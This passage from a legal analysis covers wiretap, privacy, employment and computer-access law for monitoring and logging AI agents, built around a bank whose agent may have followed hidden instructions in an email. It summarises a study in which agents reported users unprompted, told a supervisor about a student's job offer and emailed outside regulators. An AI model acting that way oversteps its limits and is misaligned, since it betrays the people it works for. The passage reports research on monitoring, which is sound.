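Both cases depend on whether the vendor is an outsider or a tool of the business that hired it. California's courts developed this distinction in two telephone cases. In Rogers v. Ulrich (1975), a man recorded his own call, and the court found no violation because the other person on the line knew he was listening. In Ribas v. Clark (1985), a woman let someone else listen in on a call with her husband, and the court objected to the "unannounced second auditor".

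Some judges compare a software vendor to the tape recorder in Rogers. In Graham v. Noom (2021), FullStory's software recorded what visitors did on a website and let the site's owner replay it. The judge held that FullStory was an extension of the owner, since nobody alleged that it had used the recordings for itself. Under this "extension" test, plaintiffs must allege that the vendor actually used the data for itself.

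Other judges ask only whether the vendor could use the messages for its own purposes. The leading example of this "capability" test is Javier v. Assurance IQ (2023). The judge pointed out that section 631 punishes the use of intercepted information in a separate clause, which would be largely redundant if reading a message were unlawful only when the reader also used it. The judge also noted that the court in Ribas had not asked what the listener meant to do with the conversation.

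More judges have been adopting the capability test, including those in Ambriz and Taylor and, in November 2025, a San Diego judge in Valencia v. Invoca, a case about software that analyses calls. These are trial court rulings, which do not bind other judges. Cotter concludes that a vendor may avoid liability if its agent serves only the business that hired it and the vendor does not use the data internally.

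A developer that monitors for safety could lose under either test. If it scans messages to protect its own model and its other customers, it arguably uses them for its own purposes, so it could lose even under the extension test. A developer has the best defence if it has made itself unable to look at the messages. Zero data retention therefore helps somewhat under wiretap law too, although the developer's classifiers still scan each request.

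### California's 2026 reform

In 2025 Senator Anna Caballero introduced SB 690, a bill that in its original form would have solved much of this problem. According to Klein Moynihan (2026), that version exempted internet communications used for a "commercial business purpose" from all claims under CIPA. A developer could have argued that keeping its product safe was such a purpose. The legislature removed the exemption before passing the bill unanimously in August 2026, and the governor signed it on 30 September.

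According to GovBuddy's *SB 690* (2026), the version that became law deals only with "pen registers", devices that record whom someone communicates with but not what they say. Private plaintiffs can no longer sue companies over pen registers on websites, online applications or mobile applications, though the state's Attorney General still can. The change also applies to pending claims from the previous two years. Such suits had grown from about 600 to nearly 4,000 since Senator Anna Caballero introduced the bill, according to her office's *Senator Caballero's SB 690 Passed the California Legislature with bipartisan support* (2026).

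The reform may help a developer that logs an online agent's activity without the contents of its messages, which was already the safest kind of log. Goodwin's *California Curbs CIPA "Pen Register" Suits* (2026) notes that sections 631 and 632 are unchanged, so the reform doesn't help a developer that logs message contents. The governor urged the legislature to go further when he signed the bill, and Caballero's spokesperson told CalMatters (2026) that the legislature would probably have to return to the issue.

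### The bank logs its agent's email

The bank can almost certainly keep the text of its agent's email to the supplier and of the reply. The agent wrote on the bank's behalf from one of the bank's email accounts, so the bank is a party to the exchange, which is enough under federal law. US courts also generally do not apply the Wiretap Act to interceptions abroad, and the bank keeps its log in Frankfurt.

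Being outside the state gives a company less protection under California law. In Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney (2006), the state's supreme court applied CIPA to a brokerage in Georgia that recorded calls with clients in California. But the bank does not violate section 631, because it is a party to the emails. Section 632 could apply only if the emails were confidential. Koh dismissed the section 632 claim in the Gmail case because email senders generally know that recipients can store and forward their messages.

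If the agent phoned the supplier instead, the bank would need the supplier's consent to record the call, because section 632 covers confidential calls and section 632.7 covers almost any call to a mobile phone. The answer would also change if the agent used the engineer's private email account, because the bank would no longer clearly be a party to the messages.

### The developer scans the same email

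The developer's position depends partly on which communication is at issue. The bank deliberately sends each prompt to the developer, so the developer is a party to the prompt and would focus on that if the supplier sued. The supplier would focus on its correspondence with the bank, to which the developer is not a party.

Under federal law, the bank's consent is enough for both emails. California law also requires the supplier's consent, and nobody asked for it. The developer's best remaining argument is that it did not read either email in transit. Its own model composed the first email, so its computers held the text before there was a message to intercept. The supplier's reply had already reached the bank's mailbox when the agent opened it.

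This argument is fairly strong for ordinary email but weak for live conversation. If the agent handled a phone call or chat with the supplier, each remark would reach the developer's servers as the supplier made it, much as Taylor's order reached ConverseNow. Judges also accept allegations about timing quite readily at the start of a case. In November 2026, a judge let a website tracking claim proceed because the plaintiff had plausibly alleged that someone read her communications in transit, according to Law360's *Laser Hair Removal Co. Can't Shave Google Tracking Suit*.

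The developer could also make the monitor serve only the bank, with alerts going only to the bank and the developer having no right to use the text. The monitor would then start to resemble the tape recorder in Rogers. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards come closer to this arrangement than its 30-day retention rule does. A notice in the agent's emails that an AI provider may screen replies for misuse would also help, because a supplier that replied after reading it could not easily claim that it had not consented.

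### Two agents and no human reader

Suppose the supplier also uses an agent, and the two agents settle the format change. No human reads their exchange until an engineer opens the log. The exchange could still legally be a communication, because the federal definition covers almost any transfer of writing or data and does not require a human author.

An agent cannot be a party because it is not a legal person. The natural reading is that the bank and the supplier are the parties and the agents are their instruments, like fax machines. On that reading, the two companies' consent is what counts, and either company can log its own agent's side of the exchange. Messages between two of the bank's own agents would have only one party, so no outsider could object.

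The two developers complicate this. In Taylor, the court treated the company behind Domino's AI assistant as a third party, rather than treating the assistant as Domino's own tool. If a court applied that reasoning here, each developer could be an eavesdropper on the other company's messages. The bank has consented to monitoring by its own developer but not by the supplier's. If both companies used the same developer, and both contracts allowed it to scan messages for misuse, the developer might already have everyone's consent.

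Agents could perhaps obtain consent from each other. California's law on electronic transactions allows automated programs to form a contract even if no person reviews what they do. An agent could therefore begin an exchange by stating that its provider monitors messages, and the other agent could accept on its company's behalf. Courts do not appear to have decided whether this would satisfy CIPA. A plaintiff might also struggle to show an injury if agents wrote all the messages and quoted nothing that a person wrote.

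### Confidentiality of communications in the EU

The bank also has to consider European law. Article 5(1) of the ePrivacy Directive, a 2002 law on privacy in electronic communications, requires every member state to protect the confidentiality of messages sent over public networks and publicly available communications services. National law must prohibit anyone other than the users from listening to, tapping, storing or otherwise intercepting those messages without the consent of the users concerned, unless a law authorises it. This consent requirement is closer to California's rule than to the federal one, because "the users concerned" normally means the people at both ends.

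The rule has no equivalent of the GDPR's "legitimate interests" basis, so a company it covers cannot rely on a balancing test. The EU extended the rule to webmail and messaging apps in December 2020, and soon had to pass a temporary exception so that providers could keep looking for child abuse material. Scans for viruses and spam have been less controversial. In 2006, the EU's privacy regulators accepted that email providers could justify these scans by their duty to keep their services secure.

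The directive binds the member states, whose laws then bind telephone companies, internet providers, email and messaging services, and outsiders who tap into them. It probably does not prevent the Frankfurt bank from logging its agent's correspondence, because the bank is the intended recipient of the supplier's reply. The developer's service is probably not the kind of communications service the directive covers either, because a person instructing a model is not exchanging messages with another person. That would change if a developer built its agent into a public email or messaging service and scanned what users wrote to one another.

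The directive is even harder than CIPA to apply to messages between two agents, because it defines a user as a natural person. An engineer who starts an agent and lets it send emails is presumably the user of the email service. But if an agent runs every night on a schedule, it is hard to say whose consent the directive requires.

### Whether anyone has sued over safety monitoring

Most suits so far accuse companies of profiting from conversations or of recording them without telling everyone involved. Three law-firm surveys from May, August and October 2026 describe no suit over monitoring an AI system for misuse or misbehaviour. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the surveys focus on prominent consumer class actions.

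Two recent cases also involve AI products whose makers allegedly use people's conversations to improve their models. In Thompson v. SoundHound, a woman who called a Chipotle restaurant alleges that a voice agent took her credit card details and that the agent's maker kept the call for this purpose. In Chamberlain v. Granola, a participant in an online meeting complains that another participant switched on a note-taking program she could not see. Bleicher and Landis note that Granola allegedly uses anonymised meeting data to improve its models by default on some plans, and that people without an account cannot opt out.

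Thele v. Google comes closest to a complaint about scanning itself. The plaintiffs allege that Google let its Gemini model analyse their emails, chats and meetings by default. In July 2026 a federal judge dismissed the complaint because they had not identified any personal information that Gemini had read, or explained how they had been harmed. They have since amended the complaint. People whose messages passed through a safety monitor might have the same difficulty, since they would rarely know what the monitor had read.

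Plaintiffs have good tactical reasons to prefer cases about training. They can cite a privacy policy that promises to "improve our services" with customers' calls as evidence that the vendor uses the calls for itself, and a jury may resent a company that profits from private conversations more than one that looks for criminals. But CIPA has no exception for good motives, and motive is irrelevant under the capability test. A developer that used flagged conversations to train a better misuse detector would be particularly exposed, because it would be both monitoring for safety and improving its product with other people's messages.

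## Employment law: when watching an agent means watching the worker who runs it

Because the Frankfurt agent worked under the engineer's account, its log is also a record of her working day. The bank keeps the log to supervise the software, but a manager could just as easily use it to supervise her. From a few weeks of entries, the manager could work out when she starts and stops, how long she spends on a task, how often she has to correct an instruction, and how much of her job she leaves to the agent.

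Many European countries have their own rules about such records, on top of the GDPR's legitimate-interest test. These rules mostly require the employer to inform its staff, consult their representatives or reach an agreement with them before monitoring starts, and rarely forbid the monitoring itself.

### Co-determination in Germany

Where employees in Germany have elected a works council, their employer needs the council's agreement before it introduces or uses a technical device "intended" to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. This right, known as co-determination, comes from section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act. If the two sides cannot agree, the decision goes to a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The council can therefore delay a system and attach conditions to it, but it has no absolute veto.

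The courts have long read the word "intended" broadly, so it can cover a log that the bank keeps only for security. In *1 ABR 16/23* (Bundesarbeitsgericht, 2024), decided in July 2024, Germany's federal labour court applied that reading to a clothing chain that wanted to use about 34 headsets in a shop in Saxony. Everybody with a headset shared one channel, so managers could listen to their staff at any time, though the system could not record speech. The court held that a device is intended to monitor if it is objectively capable of collecting information about an employee's behaviour or performance. The employer's actual intention is irrelevant, and the device does not need to record or store anything.

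An agent that the bank supplies under company accounts easily meets this test. Its log is a lasting record and captures far more than a headset does.

The works council in the headset case still lost. The chain's central IT department in Dublin ran the system for every shop, so the right to agree belonged to the company-wide works council instead. A bank that gives the same agent to all its branches would probably also negotiate once, with its company-wide works council.

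If an employer goes ahead with an AI system without the works council's agreement, the council can ask a labour court to block its introduction or suspend it if it is already running, according to the law firm Covington's overview *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (July 2026). A court may also decide that employees did not have to follow instructions based on the system. The duty to reach agreement covers systems older than the works council if a newly elected council asserts its rights. The employer must pay for any expert the council needs to assess the AI.

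The law is less clear about logs the bank has already collected. The federal labour court ruled in *1 ABR 31/19* (Bundesarbeitsgericht, 2021) that a works council can demand an end to an unlawful situation, but not the reversal of its consequences. The bank would have to stop logging. Whether it would also have to delete old logs depends on whether keeping them is part of the unlawful situation or a consequence of it, and there are reasonable arguments for both readings.

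German industry has wanted to narrow the rule for some time. Bitkom, the digital industry association, proposed in its *Stellungnahme zur Mitbestimmung* (2023) that co-determination should apply only when an employer actually uses data to monitor behaviour or performance. The bank could then log its agents without the works council's consent, as long as managers didn't use the logs to monitor staff. Covington expects some change, because the governing coalition wants employers to be able to introduce AI faster and has asked employers' associations and unions for proposals. The coalition also says it will respect works councils' rights, so the change may not go as far as Bitkom proposed.

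### The Hamburg ruling on ChatGPT

In January 2024, in one of the first German rulings on generative AI at work, the Hamburg Labour Court refused a group works council's request for an interim injunction to make an employer block ChatGPT. Schulke and Papke describe the case in *Germany*, a law-firm summary. The employer let its staff use ChatGPT in a web browser and published guidelines for its use. Employees had to open private accounts and pay for them themselves.

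The employer had not installed ChatGPT on its computers or provided company accounts, and it could not monitor private ones. The court therefore found no device intended to monitor employees. It accepted that the browser's own records could count as such a device, but the employer and the works council already had an agreement about browsers. The works council had a right to information and consultation about AI under section 90 of the Act, but a breach of that right would not have justified an injunction.

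The ruling appears to favour employers that don't know how their staff use AI. A company has to negotiate if it provides accounts and keeps logs, but it can start immediately if it has staff use private accounts. Using private accounts leaves the company worse placed if something goes wrong, because only the developer has a full record and the company has no contract with the developer.

The effect is limited. This was a first-instance court's interim decision about a chatbot, and Schulke and Papke expect a different result for company accounts. An employer that provided company accounts and switched off the log might still need agreement, as the headset system did even though it stored no conversations. Once a company account has triggered co-determination, the employer has to negotiate anyway, and a security log adds one more item to that negotiation.

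An employer may need its works council's agreement even if another company keeps the log. In 2004 the federal labour court held that an employer needed this agreement before telling staff to use a fingerprint scanner on a customer's premises, even though the customer ran the scanner. A bank that requires its engineers to use an agent whose developer logs every run could face the same argument.

The law therefore gives an employer a much stronger reason to stay out of the arrangement altogether than to provide a tool and keep less detailed logs of its use. The Frankfurt bank could hardly stay out, because an engineer who used a private account would be sending customers' payment records to a company with which the bank had no contract. That would breach the GDPR regardless of the works council's view. A small design studio with no sensitive data might well be tempted to stay out.

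### French consultation and the Amazon fine

French employers with at least 50 employees must consult an elected body, the social and economic committee, before they introduce new technology or a means of monitoring staff. The committee has one month to give an opinion, or two if it calls in an expert. The employer must wait until the consultation ends, but may then go ahead even if the opinion is negative. In February 2025, a court in Nanterre ordered a company to suspend AI tools it had begun to pilot before the consultation was over. French law also requires employers to tell employees in advance about any system that collects personal information about them.

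A dispute over Amazon's French warehouses gives a better idea of how much an employer may record. The French privacy regulator, the CNIL, fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million in December 2023. As Brussels Signal's *French regulator hammers Amazon with €32 million fine over ‘intrusive staff surveillance’* (2024) reported, it called the company's system for monitoring staff "excessively intrusive". The data came from the handheld scanners that workers use to register goods. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* explains the three indicators in dispute:

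- "Stow machine gun" flagged two scans less than 1.25 seconds apart while a worker was putting goods on shelves.
- "Idle time" flagged a scanner that had been inactive for more than ten minutes.
- "Latency time" covered the minutes just before and after a scheduled break.

France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, disagreed with much of the CNIL's reasoning in December 2025. It found that the first indicator helped catch storage errors and did not force anyone to work faster, and that the other two were limited enough to be proportionate. ACA-Europe's *Flash 1/2026* (2026), a digest of national rulings, reports that the court still upheld an important finding that Amazon had breached the principle of data minimisation by keeping all the indicators, without distinction, for 31 days and for several purposes. The court reduced the fine to €15 million.

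A monitor that raises an alarm when an agent fails to log in resembles the indicators that the court accepted, because it reacts to a specific event. A complete log that the bank keeps for a month and consults whenever a need arises is closer to what the court rejected. The 31 days in that case are nearly the same as the 30 days for which Anthropic and OpenAI keep data by default, but the court did not set a limit. Amazon had failed to show why it needed each indicator for so long for purposes such as planning work and advising staff. A bank can give a better reason for keeping a security log, since intrusions often go undetected for weeks, but it would have to justify keeping each kind of record.

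### Italy's 21 days

Article 4 of Italy's 1970 Workers' Statute covers tools that would let an employer monitor staff remotely. The employer may use them only for organisational needs, workplace safety or the protection of its property, and must first reach an agreement with the union representatives or, failing that, get permission from the labour inspectorate. Since a 2015 reform, the agreement requirement has not applied to the tools that employees use to do their work.

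Email is such a tool, but mail server records can reveal who wrote to whom and when. In guidance from June 2024, the Italian privacy regulator, the Garante, advised employers to keep this metadata for no more than about 21 days. It had earlier advised seven days, and employers had objected. An employer can keep the metadata longer if it demonstrates a specific need, but it must then generally follow the Article 4 procedure, because a long record of who wrote to whom becomes a way to monitor staff. In 2025 the Garante fined the Lombardy region €50,000, partly for keeping such metadata for 90 days without a union agreement.

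The guidance concerns mail servers, but an agent log contains the same metadata for every email the agent sends. If an Italian company applied the 21-day limit to its whole agent log, it would lose the records of most of a slow attack. On the last day of the 48-day invoice fraud, an investigator could see only two of the five requests, the lookalike web address and the final email, because the other three came before day 27. The company can keep the log for longer if the unions agree, since the 21-day limit applies only when an employer acts alone.

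### Notice in the United States

American employers face much lighter rules. New York, Connecticut and Delaware require them to notify employees that they monitor email and internet use. In New York, the employer must give each new employee written notice, have the employee acknowledge it, and display it at work. The civil penalty is $500 for a first offence and $3,000 for the third and any later one. The law exempts systems that manage traffic volume or protect the network, provided they do not target particular people. None of the three states requires employers to negotiate, and most states do not even require notice.

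The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects the right of most private-sector employees to organise. An employer may not spy on union activity or give staff the impression that it does. It may also have to bargain with a union about new forms of surveillance, and the federal labour board decided in 1997 that this duty covered hidden cameras. In 2022 the board's top lawyer proposed that intrusive electronic monitoring be presumed unlawful if it would discourage employees from organising, but her successor withdrew the proposal in February 2025.

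An employer could infringe the Act by searching an agent's log for union messages that the agent had read in somebody's inbox, but a search for failed logins would be safe. A developer in San Francisco can therefore log nearly everything that its employees' agents do inside the company. Employment law will require little more than a notice, and may not require even that.

### Meta's keystroke programme

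In April 2026 Meta told its US employees about its Model Capability Initiative. *Meta's Worker Surveillance Tests EU Rules on AI and Labor* (Carolan, 2026) describes software on work computers that would record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and take periodic screenshots. Meta wanted to use the recordings to train AI agents, which still had trouble with basic tasks such as using dropdown menus. It told employees that they could not opt out on a company laptop, and that it would not use the data for anything else, including performance management.

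More than 1,800 Meta employees signed a petition against the programme, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). They feared that it would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some expected the resulting agents to replace them. Meta then let people pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. Washenko (2026) reported in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* that Meta halted the programme in June because employees throughout the company had been able to see sensitive data. A Meta engineer had discovered the problem, and the exposed data included private conversations. The programme was still suspended in September, and Meta indicated that participation would be voluntary if it returned.

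Meta did not apply the programme in Europe. Carolan says this is because EU privacy law does not permit such surveillance, but Meta confirmed only that the programme was for US-based staff. The GDPR does not ban keystroke recording outright, but Meta would have struggled to show that it needed to record everyone, all day, with no opt-out. In Germany, a works council could have stopped the programme before it began.

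Legislators wrote the employment rules for cases like this, and this one gives some support to the German courts' test. Meta promised not to judge anyone by the recordings, and there is no sign that it broke that promise. Under Bitkom's proposal, the promise would have been enough to avoid co-determination. But the employees were harmed when their colleagues could read the data, regardless of how Meta meant to use it. A bank's agent logs could leak in the same way.

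The Meta case is much weaker as an argument against logging agents. Meta recorded people to build software, and it could have paid volunteers for the same data. The Frankfurt bank has no other way to find out what its agent did, and it collects information about a person only incidentally, while recording the software.

### Finding agents that nobody approved

An employer can only log the agents it knows about. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a survey of 48,000 people in which 44% admitted using AI at work in ways that broke their employer's policies. The paper presents Agent Detector, a program that looks for unapproved agents on Windows computers. Every hour, it checks which programs are contacting an AI service, whether those programs also run commands, and which AI tools have been installed or configured.

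The program's designers tried to protect privacy from the start. It never reads content or blocks anything. When it finds an agent, it shows the employee a notice and records that the employee has acknowledged it, so nobody is watched in secret.

Canale and Soulis tested Agent Detector on one workstation with 12 artificial agents and 9 harmless workloads, running each test five times. Some of the harmless programs behaved exactly like agents but talked to a service with no AI behind it. Two simpler detectors, which looked only at behaviour, flagged all of these, while Agent Detector flagged none. It found every agent in most of the runs. An agent that worked only intermittently showed up in about one scan in three, and the program can miss agents that run very briefly. The test was small, as the paper acknowledges, and is better evidence of what such a detector can detect than of how often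 it would succeed in a real company.

The notice would largely satisfy the American notice laws, and a program that ignores content is easier to defend under the GDPR. In Germany, the employer would still need the works council's agreement, because a record that a particular employee ran an unapproved agent and clicked to acknowledge the notice is information about her behaviour. The design should make that agreement easier to get, since the council can see how little the program collects. However, the employer would learn only that an agent exists, and would need a proper log to find out what it did.

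### Agents that report on their users

The agent itself can also watch workers, which gives works councils another reason for caution. *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (Jeong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested this in June with 330 invented scenarios from companies, schools and police forces. In each, an agent had an ordinary task and access to eleven files. Five contained evidence of some problem, five were routine paperwork, and one listed people the agent could contact. The problems ranged from dangerous products to private matters such as an employee's plans to change jobs.

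Six of the ten models reported the user without being explicitly told to. By adjusting the agents' standing instructions over a few rounds, the researchers could get almost all the models to report in more than 75% of cases. They also set up Claude Cowork, a commercial agent, to help a doctoral student organise his work and send summaries to his supervisor. The agent found a job offer from a start-up in the student's files and told the supervisor about it. In several other tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the employer's surveillance as the real misconduct and emailed outside regulators about it.

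The scenarios were artificial, and Jeong and colleagues know of no employer that has done this. But the results weaken any proposal to exempt AI agents from employment law for the sake of safety. The access that makes an agent worth monitoring also makes it very capable of informing on employees, and an employer can instruct it to do so with a few lines of text that the employee never sees. An exemption that lets employers monitor agents would have to exclude using agents to monitor workers, but the same log can serve both purposes.

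### Giving the agent its own account

The bank could separate the agent's actions from the engineer's by giving the agent its own account. The bank's systems would then show that a payments agent, not the engineer, had tried to log in. The bank could also give that account fewer permissions than the engineer has, which might have prevented the attempt.

The headset ruling suggests that this could also take some logs outside co-determination. An internet portal showed the Dublin IT staff when each headset had connected. The Bundesarbeitsgericht held that this part of the system did not monitor employees, because they took headsets at random from a shared pool and nobody recorded who had which. For co-determination to apply, the data has to be traceable to an individual, except in small groups where pressure on the group falls on each member. The court had once found this for teams of six to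 eight people paid by their joint output.

No reported decision seems to have applied this reasoning to an agent's account. It would probably work out as follows:

| Arrangement | What the employer can see | Is agreement needed in Germany? |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's private account | Almost nothing | No, according to the Hamburg court |
| Company account in the employee's name | Everything, beside her name | Yes |
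| Agent's own account, started by one employee | Everything, with her request in the text | Probably |
| Agent's own account, running every night for a large department | Everything, with no link to one person | Probably not |

In the third arrangement, the account no longer carries the engineer's name, but she can still be identified from the log. The court pointed out that managers could identify a speaker on the headsets by voice, by what was said, or with the help of the duty roster. The engineer could be identified just as easily from her request. The bank also needs to know who started an agent, in case a person was behind the misconduct. It could keep the link between worker and log in a separate file and open it only after an alert, but as long as the link exists, a works council can argue that the log is traceable to the worker.

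### Agreements that rule out performance review

For most agents, then, the bank will have to negotiate, and the main thing it can offer is a promise not to use the logs to assess anyone. IG Metall, the metalworkers' union, quotes Holger Schott, a works council member at the vehicle supplier ZF Wabco, who says employees' greatest fear about "the robot colleague" is being monitored. He advises ruling out monitoring of performance and behaviour from the start.

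A ban worded that broadly could stop the bank from investigating anything its engineers do through an agent. A more useful agreement would let a program scan every run for security problems, let a few named people open the runs it flags, and bar managers from seeing any of it. The bank could use a log against an employee only where there is concrete evidence of serious wrongdoing, and a works council member would have to be present when somebody opens it. The employee would also have a right to see the log.

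Security monitors change often, and if the bank had to negotiate every update, its monitoring would always be out of date. The clothing chain in the headset case had a framework agreement for all its IT systems and added an annex for each new one. vbw's *Muster Betriebsvereinbarung zur Nutzung von KI* (2025), a model agreement from a Bavarian employers' association, has a similar structure. It also requires the employer to train staff in how an AI system works, including its privacy and security settings, and lets the works council attend. The bank could agree with its works council in advance that new detection rules need no further consent as long as they cover the same kinds of incident and the same people see the results.

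Such an agreement cannot make unlawful monitoring lawful, because the EU's Court of Justice held in December 2024 that works agreements must meet all the GDPR's standards and that judges may check whether they do. It also cannot guarantee that a log will stay out of a dismissal case, because the German federal labour court ruled in 2023 that a works agreement cannot prevent a court from considering evidence that the law would otherwise admit.

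If the Frankfurt bank had signed an agreement like this before introducing the agent, the failed login would have set off an alert, and a security analyst would have opened the run. The account would have pointed to the engineer, but the model's reasoning and the supplier's email would have shown whether the agent had acted by itself or followed hidden instructions. The engineer could have asked for a copy of these records as proof. To find out why the import took three days to repair, her manager would have had to ask her.

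## Laws on access to devices and computers

The Frankfurt agent's harness runs on the engineer's laptop, while the model runs on the developer's servers in the United States. Privacy, wiretap and employment laws depend mostly on whose information is in the log, but other laws depend on whose machine the log comes from. These laws protect phones, laptops and computer systems from being entered, or having data stored on them or read from them, without permission. They affect developers that want to record what an agent does on a customer's device and outside researchers who want to examine someone else's agent.

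### Where the agent runs

If an agent's harness and tools run on the developer's servers, the developer can record everything the agent does there. The user's laptop may show nothing. Canale and Soulis excluded such agents from their detector's scope because they leave no footprint on the device.

In Frankfurt, the developer sees only what the harness puts into a prompt. If the agent writes a script and schedules it to run every night, the developer sees the script's text but not what the script does after the session ends.

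If the model also runs on the laptop, its developer cannot see what it does. Programs such as Ollama let people run downloadable models this way, and Canale and Soulis point out that this produces no outside traffic for a network monitor to detect. Even a monitor on the same laptop can miss an agent. Canale and Soulis's own detector could not detect one that ran inside a Linux system hosted on a Windows computer.

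To fill these gaps, a developer or deployer could install a safety recorder, which logs the agent's commands and file access on the device and reports them. In the EU, the recorder would fall under Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, the same rule that governs cookies.

### The EU rule on users' devices

Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, the 2002 law that also protects the confidentiality of messages, requires consent to store information on a user's device or to access information already there. Consent is not required if the sole purpose is to transmit a communication, or if the storage or access is strictly necessary to provide an online service that the subscriber or user has explicitly requested. A legitimate interest does not remove the need for consent, as is also the case under the directive's rule on messages.

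The EU's privacy regulators read the rule broadly in the EDPB's *Guidelines 2/2023 on Technical Scope of Art. 5(3) of ePrivacy Directive* (2023). They adopted a final version in October 2024 with few changes, according to Mondaq's *EDPB reiterates its broad reading of the cookie rule* (2023). A recorder on the Frankfurt laptop would meet each part of their test:

- The information need not be personal data, so taking the engineer's name out of the log makes no difference. The Board's example is a virus, which intrudes on a device without involving anybody's data.
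- The user may own the device, rent it or have it from someone else. A company laptop therefore counts.
- A company gains access if it distributes software that then contacts a server of its own accord. A recorder that reports to the developer does this.
- Storage has no minimum duration, and working memory counts as well as a hard disk. A recorder that holds a line of the log for a second before sending it has stored it.

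The rule applies only where a publicly available communications service is involved. The laptop connects to the developer over the internet, so this limit doesn't exempt the developer. It might exempt the bank if the recorder sent its data only to a server on the bank's own closed network.

The guidelines do not bind courts, although Mondaq's *Developments in data protection law new EDPB guidelines and opinions* describes their influence on courts and regulators as significant. The directive's wording is general, and the Court of Justice has already held that it protects any information on the device. This would weaken a developer's argument that legislators wanted to stop hidden tracking and did not have a coding agent's recorder in mind.

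### Whether a safety recorder is strictly necessary

The guidelines do not address the exceptions, and ICLE considers it unresolved whether security tools of this kind count as strictly necessary. The most useful guidance is a 2012 opinion from the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, on which cookies need no consent. It exempted cookies that protect a service the user has requested, for example by detecting repeated failed logins, but not cookies that protect other websites or services the user has not requested.

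Much of the agent's ordinary work should pass this test. The engineer asked it to repair the payment import, and it cannot do that without opening files and sending their contents to the model. The developer therefore receives most of the log without installing anything extra. Scanning that text for misuse is a further use of data the developer already has, and is governed mainly by the GDPR. However, the 2012 opinion exempted a cookie with several purposes only if each purpose qualified separately. A regulator could apply the same logic to a harness that collects text both to do the job and to study the model.

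A separate recorder is harder to fit within the exception, because the agent could repair the import without it. A recorder that only checks whether somebody has hijacked the engineer's session closely resembles the cookie that detects failed logins. One that looks for faults in the model that might recur at other banks would probably need consent, because it mainly protects people who did not request the service.

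The developer could try to avoid this by selling the agent as a supervised one, so that supervision is part of what the customer requests. Regulators would have reason to be suspicious, because any company could write its tracking into a product description. The argument is more convincing when a bank negotiated the monitoring than when a consumer clicked through standard terms.

### The employer's consent or the employee's

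Where no exception applies, the directive requires the consent of "the subscriber or user concerned", as quoted in Hunton's *EDPB publishes guidelines to clarify scope of EU cookie notice*. The bank is the subscriber because it pays for the internet connection, and the engineer is the user, so one of them has to consent.

The word "or" suggests that the bank's consent is enough. Germany's version of the rule requires the consent of the "end user", which can be a company under German telecommunications law. However, the recorder captures the activity of the person at the keyboard. If either party's consent were always enough, an employer could waive its staff's protection without asking them.

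Whose consent the law requires matters because the engineer may be unable to give valid consent. Consent under the directive must meet the GDPR's standard, so she must be free to refuse. Canale and Soulis observe that employees rarely have that freedom, and that clicking to acknowledge a notice is not consent. If the law requires her consent and she cannot validly give it, the recorder is lawful only under the exception for what is strictly necessary. If the bank's consent is enough, a clause in its contract with the developer could provide it, though the works council may also have to agree.

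I think the bank's consent is the better answer for a recorder that covers only the agent's activity on a company laptop, because the bank owns the machine, chose the agent and is responsible for what it does. The case for relying on the bank's consent is much weaker if the recorder also captures the engineer's typing. A bank that guesses wrong risks a fine of up to €300,000 under the German provision, far below the GDPR's maximum.

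A developer whose agent runs on people's own phones has no employer to ask for consent, so each user would have to agree to the recorder, and a fraudster would decline. The developer also could not safely refuse service to everyone who declined, because consent that people must give to get a product may not count as freely given. Unless the exception applies or the EU adopts one of the proposed changes to the rule, recording would therefore be voluntary and would miss many of the users it is most important to monitor for misuse.

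### Authorisation after Van Buren

Computer-misuse laws protect a wider range of machines, including the servers behind a website an agent logs in to and the developer's own servers. The main US law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which dates from the 1980s. It makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding the access one has. It covers nearly every computer connected to the internet. A private company can sue if the violation cost it at least $5,000 within a year.

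In Van Buren v. United States (2021), a police sergeant in Georgia searched a licence-plate database in return for money. He was allowed to use the database for police work, and the Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded authorised access by using it for a bad reason. A person exceeds authorised access only by entering files, folders or other areas that are off limits to them. The Court compared this to a gate that is either up or down, but did not decide whether a contract or policy can put an area off limits or only a technical barrier can.

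Cotter summarises two decisions by the federal appeals court for the western states that partly fill the gap. In hiQ v. LinkedIn (2022), the court held that collecting data from public web pages with no login probably did not violate the Act. In Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), it found that a company had violated the Act when it kept using Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop and got around Facebook's technical blocks.

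### Who authorises an agent

An agent may log in to a website with its user's permission but without the website owner's. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser with an AI assistant that can shop from customers' Amazon accounts. In March 2026 the trial court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of those accounts. The court considered Amazon's permission necessary even if customers had given theirs, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

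The appeals court lifted that order on 4 August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) reasoned that the customer accesses Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. The assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions from them, but those servers never contact Amazon's. Because Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon, the court did not have to decide whose authorisation an agent needs. It also left open whether a developer could control an assistant so closely that the developer itself would be accessing the site.

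On 10 September, the court refused to change its ruling, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. A software industry association had supported Amazon's request for a rehearing. The association complained of "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026).

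The ruling should reassure developers that keep logs of browsing agents. These logs contain pages from behind other companies' logins, but the court did not regard receiving those pages as entering the companies' computers. A tool that only records passively may carry even less legal risk. In Meta v. BrandTotal (2022), a trial judge found no violation when a browser extension copied what Facebook had already sent to the user's computer.

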